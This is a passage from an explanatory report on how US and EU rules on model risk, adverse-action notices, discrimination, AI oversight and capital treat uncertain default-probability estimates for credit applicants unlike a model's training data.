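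The test cases must include people from the targeted group whose outcomes are known. The more of these people Rabanser and colleagues removed from the test data, the less reliably the audit detected the manipulation. This is a serious limit for unfamiliar applicants. If a lender has never lent to freelancers, an auditor can't use the lender's own repayment records to check whether its doubt about them is genuine, and would need outcomes from another lender or from trial loans.

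A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, because honest lenders also have badly calibrated models. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate further. The audit covers only doubt that appears in the model's own confidence. If a lender refers applicants because a separate detector flags them as unusual, an auditor would have to examine which characteristics the detector uses and whether their default rates differ from the predictions.

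### US guidance on models

On 17 April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models, SR 11-7 from 2011, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

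Banks don't have to follow the guidance, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) implies the same exception by stating that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism.

SR 26-2 treats unfamiliar applicants as a possible weakness of the whole model. Its examples of good practice include testing a model on cases and periods outside its training data, comparing predictions with outcomes, and monitoring changes in products and clients. A bank that uses a model beyond its original purpose, such as by applying a credit-card model to $500 instalment loans, should consider further analysis and review its controls. Users should also understand the model's limitations. But the guidance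 doesn't recommend that banks measure or report how uncertain an individual applicant's default probability is.

The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, meaning systems that can act on their own. It therefore applies to a boosted-tree model that calculates a default probability, but not to a language model that generates one as text. A bank has to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems under its own risk management.

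On the same day, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew four older documents. Only one of them, examination guidance from 1997, was specifically about credit-scoring models. National banks now have to work out what supervisors expect of a credit score from guidance on models in general.

The OCC also announced that the three agencies would soon issue a request for information about model risk and banks' use of AI. Agencies use such requests to gather views before deciding whether to act, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), so the request would impose no rules. The FDIC has separately asked for information on how to improve examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but that request doesn't deal with credit models.

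In November 2026, the OCC (2026) published a framework that its examiners can use to assess generative and agentic AI, including systems that make credit decisions. The framework calls these technologies "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies have used for AI since an executive order that autumn. It bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the technology is.

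Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes a framework with four risk tiers, which places real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second highest. Examiners can consider whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for a refusal notice. The framework can also apply to individual applicants after an AI error, when a bank may identify everyone affected and assess the harm to each person.

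Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, explains that a single validation may not be enough for a system, such as a language model, whose behaviour changes with its prompts or with model updates. Examiners may also ask whether the people who oversee a system have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. An officer who sees only "6%, approve" arguably lacks the information, but the framework creates no new requirement to give her more. It applies only to banks that the OCC supervises, which leaves out many online lenders.

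### US rules on refusals and discrimination

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and applies to lenders of all kinds, protects individual applicants more directly. A lender that refuses an applicant must give her the main reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The reasons must be specific, and saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

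"The model was uncertain about you" would probably be insufficient too, because she would learn as little from it as from a low score. "Limited credit experience", which appears on the regulation's sample form, is more specific, but the lender can use it only if that was why it refused her. If it refused her because its data doesn't include her occupation, citing her credit history would be misleading.

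The duty applies to a single refusal, but it doesn't require the lender to disclose how much evidence supported the score. If a lender refuses applicants whose estimated default probability is above 10%, two applicants estimated at 12% could receive identical notices, even if one estimate is well supported and the other rests on three similar loans. Approved applicants receive no such notice, even if their default probability was badly underestimated.

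In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued Circular 2022-03 on how this duty applies to decisions based on complex algorithms. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but said at the time that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" (America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*). The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation but left the regulation in place. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

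A CFPB rule published in April 2026 changed Regulation B so that a neutral practice no longer breaches it merely by affecting one group more than another. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes an exception for neutral criteria that stand in for a protected characteristic and that a lender intentionally designs or applies to favour or disadvantage people.

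For a personal loan, the 30% and 1% referral rates would therefore not breach Regulation B by themselves, but the same difference in the UK would need a justification. A lender that pretends to be uncertain about a protected group would still breach Regulation B, because it is deliberately treating that group differently. This makes evidence of intent more important, and a calibration audit can supply only part of that evidence.

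The change took effect on 21 July 2026. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) describes its limits. Mortgage applicants can still challenge unequal effects under the Fair Housing Act, and state discrimination laws remain in force. The rule may not last. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to overturn the changes on 29 October 2026.

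### EU rules

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess the creditworthiness of individuals. The duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026. They don't cover systems that only assess companies.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider's instructions for use must state that level and how it was measured. The Act sets no minimum and doesn't require default probabilities to be calibrated. The accuracy requirement applies to the system as a whole, so a provider could report a good AUC for all applicants even if the model performs badly on recent arrivals. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring the instructions to describe, where appropriate, performance for particular groups.

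The duty of human oversight in Article 14 applies more directly to individual scores. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly and disregard that output in a particular case. An officer probably couldn't do this for the migrant in the earlier example without knowing that her 6% is based on few similar loans. But the Act doesn't expressly require the system to calculate or display that information for each applicant.

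In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations. The court held that, under EU data protection law, calculating this likelihood is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The law allows such decisions only in certain cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

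The ruling covers both confident and uncertain scores. If a lender sends only uncertain cases to a reviewer with real power to decide, those cases may fall outside the rules on automated decisions, but confident scores remain within them. The rules therefore still cover applicants unlike the training data who receive confident scores, even though the lender's system won't refer them to a reviewer.

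In February 2025, the court held in a related case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that people can demand an explanation of how an automated system used their data. Telling them how much different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. The applicant whom the boosted trees scored at 27% would then learn that having four missed payments instead of 12 would have made no difference, but would not learn that the lender had no data on anyone with more than four.

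The new Consumer Credit Directive adds a right to human review. Member states must apply it from 20 November 2026, mainly to consumer loans of up to €100,000 that aren't mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess an applicant's creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for an explanation, give her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Unlike the rules in the SCHUFA case, this right doesn't depend on whether the decision was essentially automatic.

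The directive covers individual decisions whether or not the score was uncertain, but the applicant has to ask. An applicant approved because of an unsupported 2% default probability has little reason to ask, even though she may be unable to repay.

EU capital rules come closest to requiring an allowance for uncertainty. Banks that use their own estimates of default probability to calculate how much capital they need must add a margin of conservatism that reflects the likely range of estimation errors. The margin must be larger when the data or methods are less satisfactory.

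The rules don't prescribe a single formula. Suppose a bank adds 1.28 standard errors to its estimated default rate, which would be enough in about nine cases out of ten if chance were the only source of error. An estimate of 5% would rise to 5.4% for a group of 4,000 loans and to 6.4% for a group of 400.

The margin applies to groups of borrowers and affects the bank's capital. It doesn't require the bank to add anything to an applicant's default probability when deciding on her loan. It can also be too small for unfamiliar applicants who are grouped with familiar ones. For the thousand applicants at 5% in the first section, the same formula gives 5.9%, but 20% of the fifty unfamiliar applicants among them defaulted.
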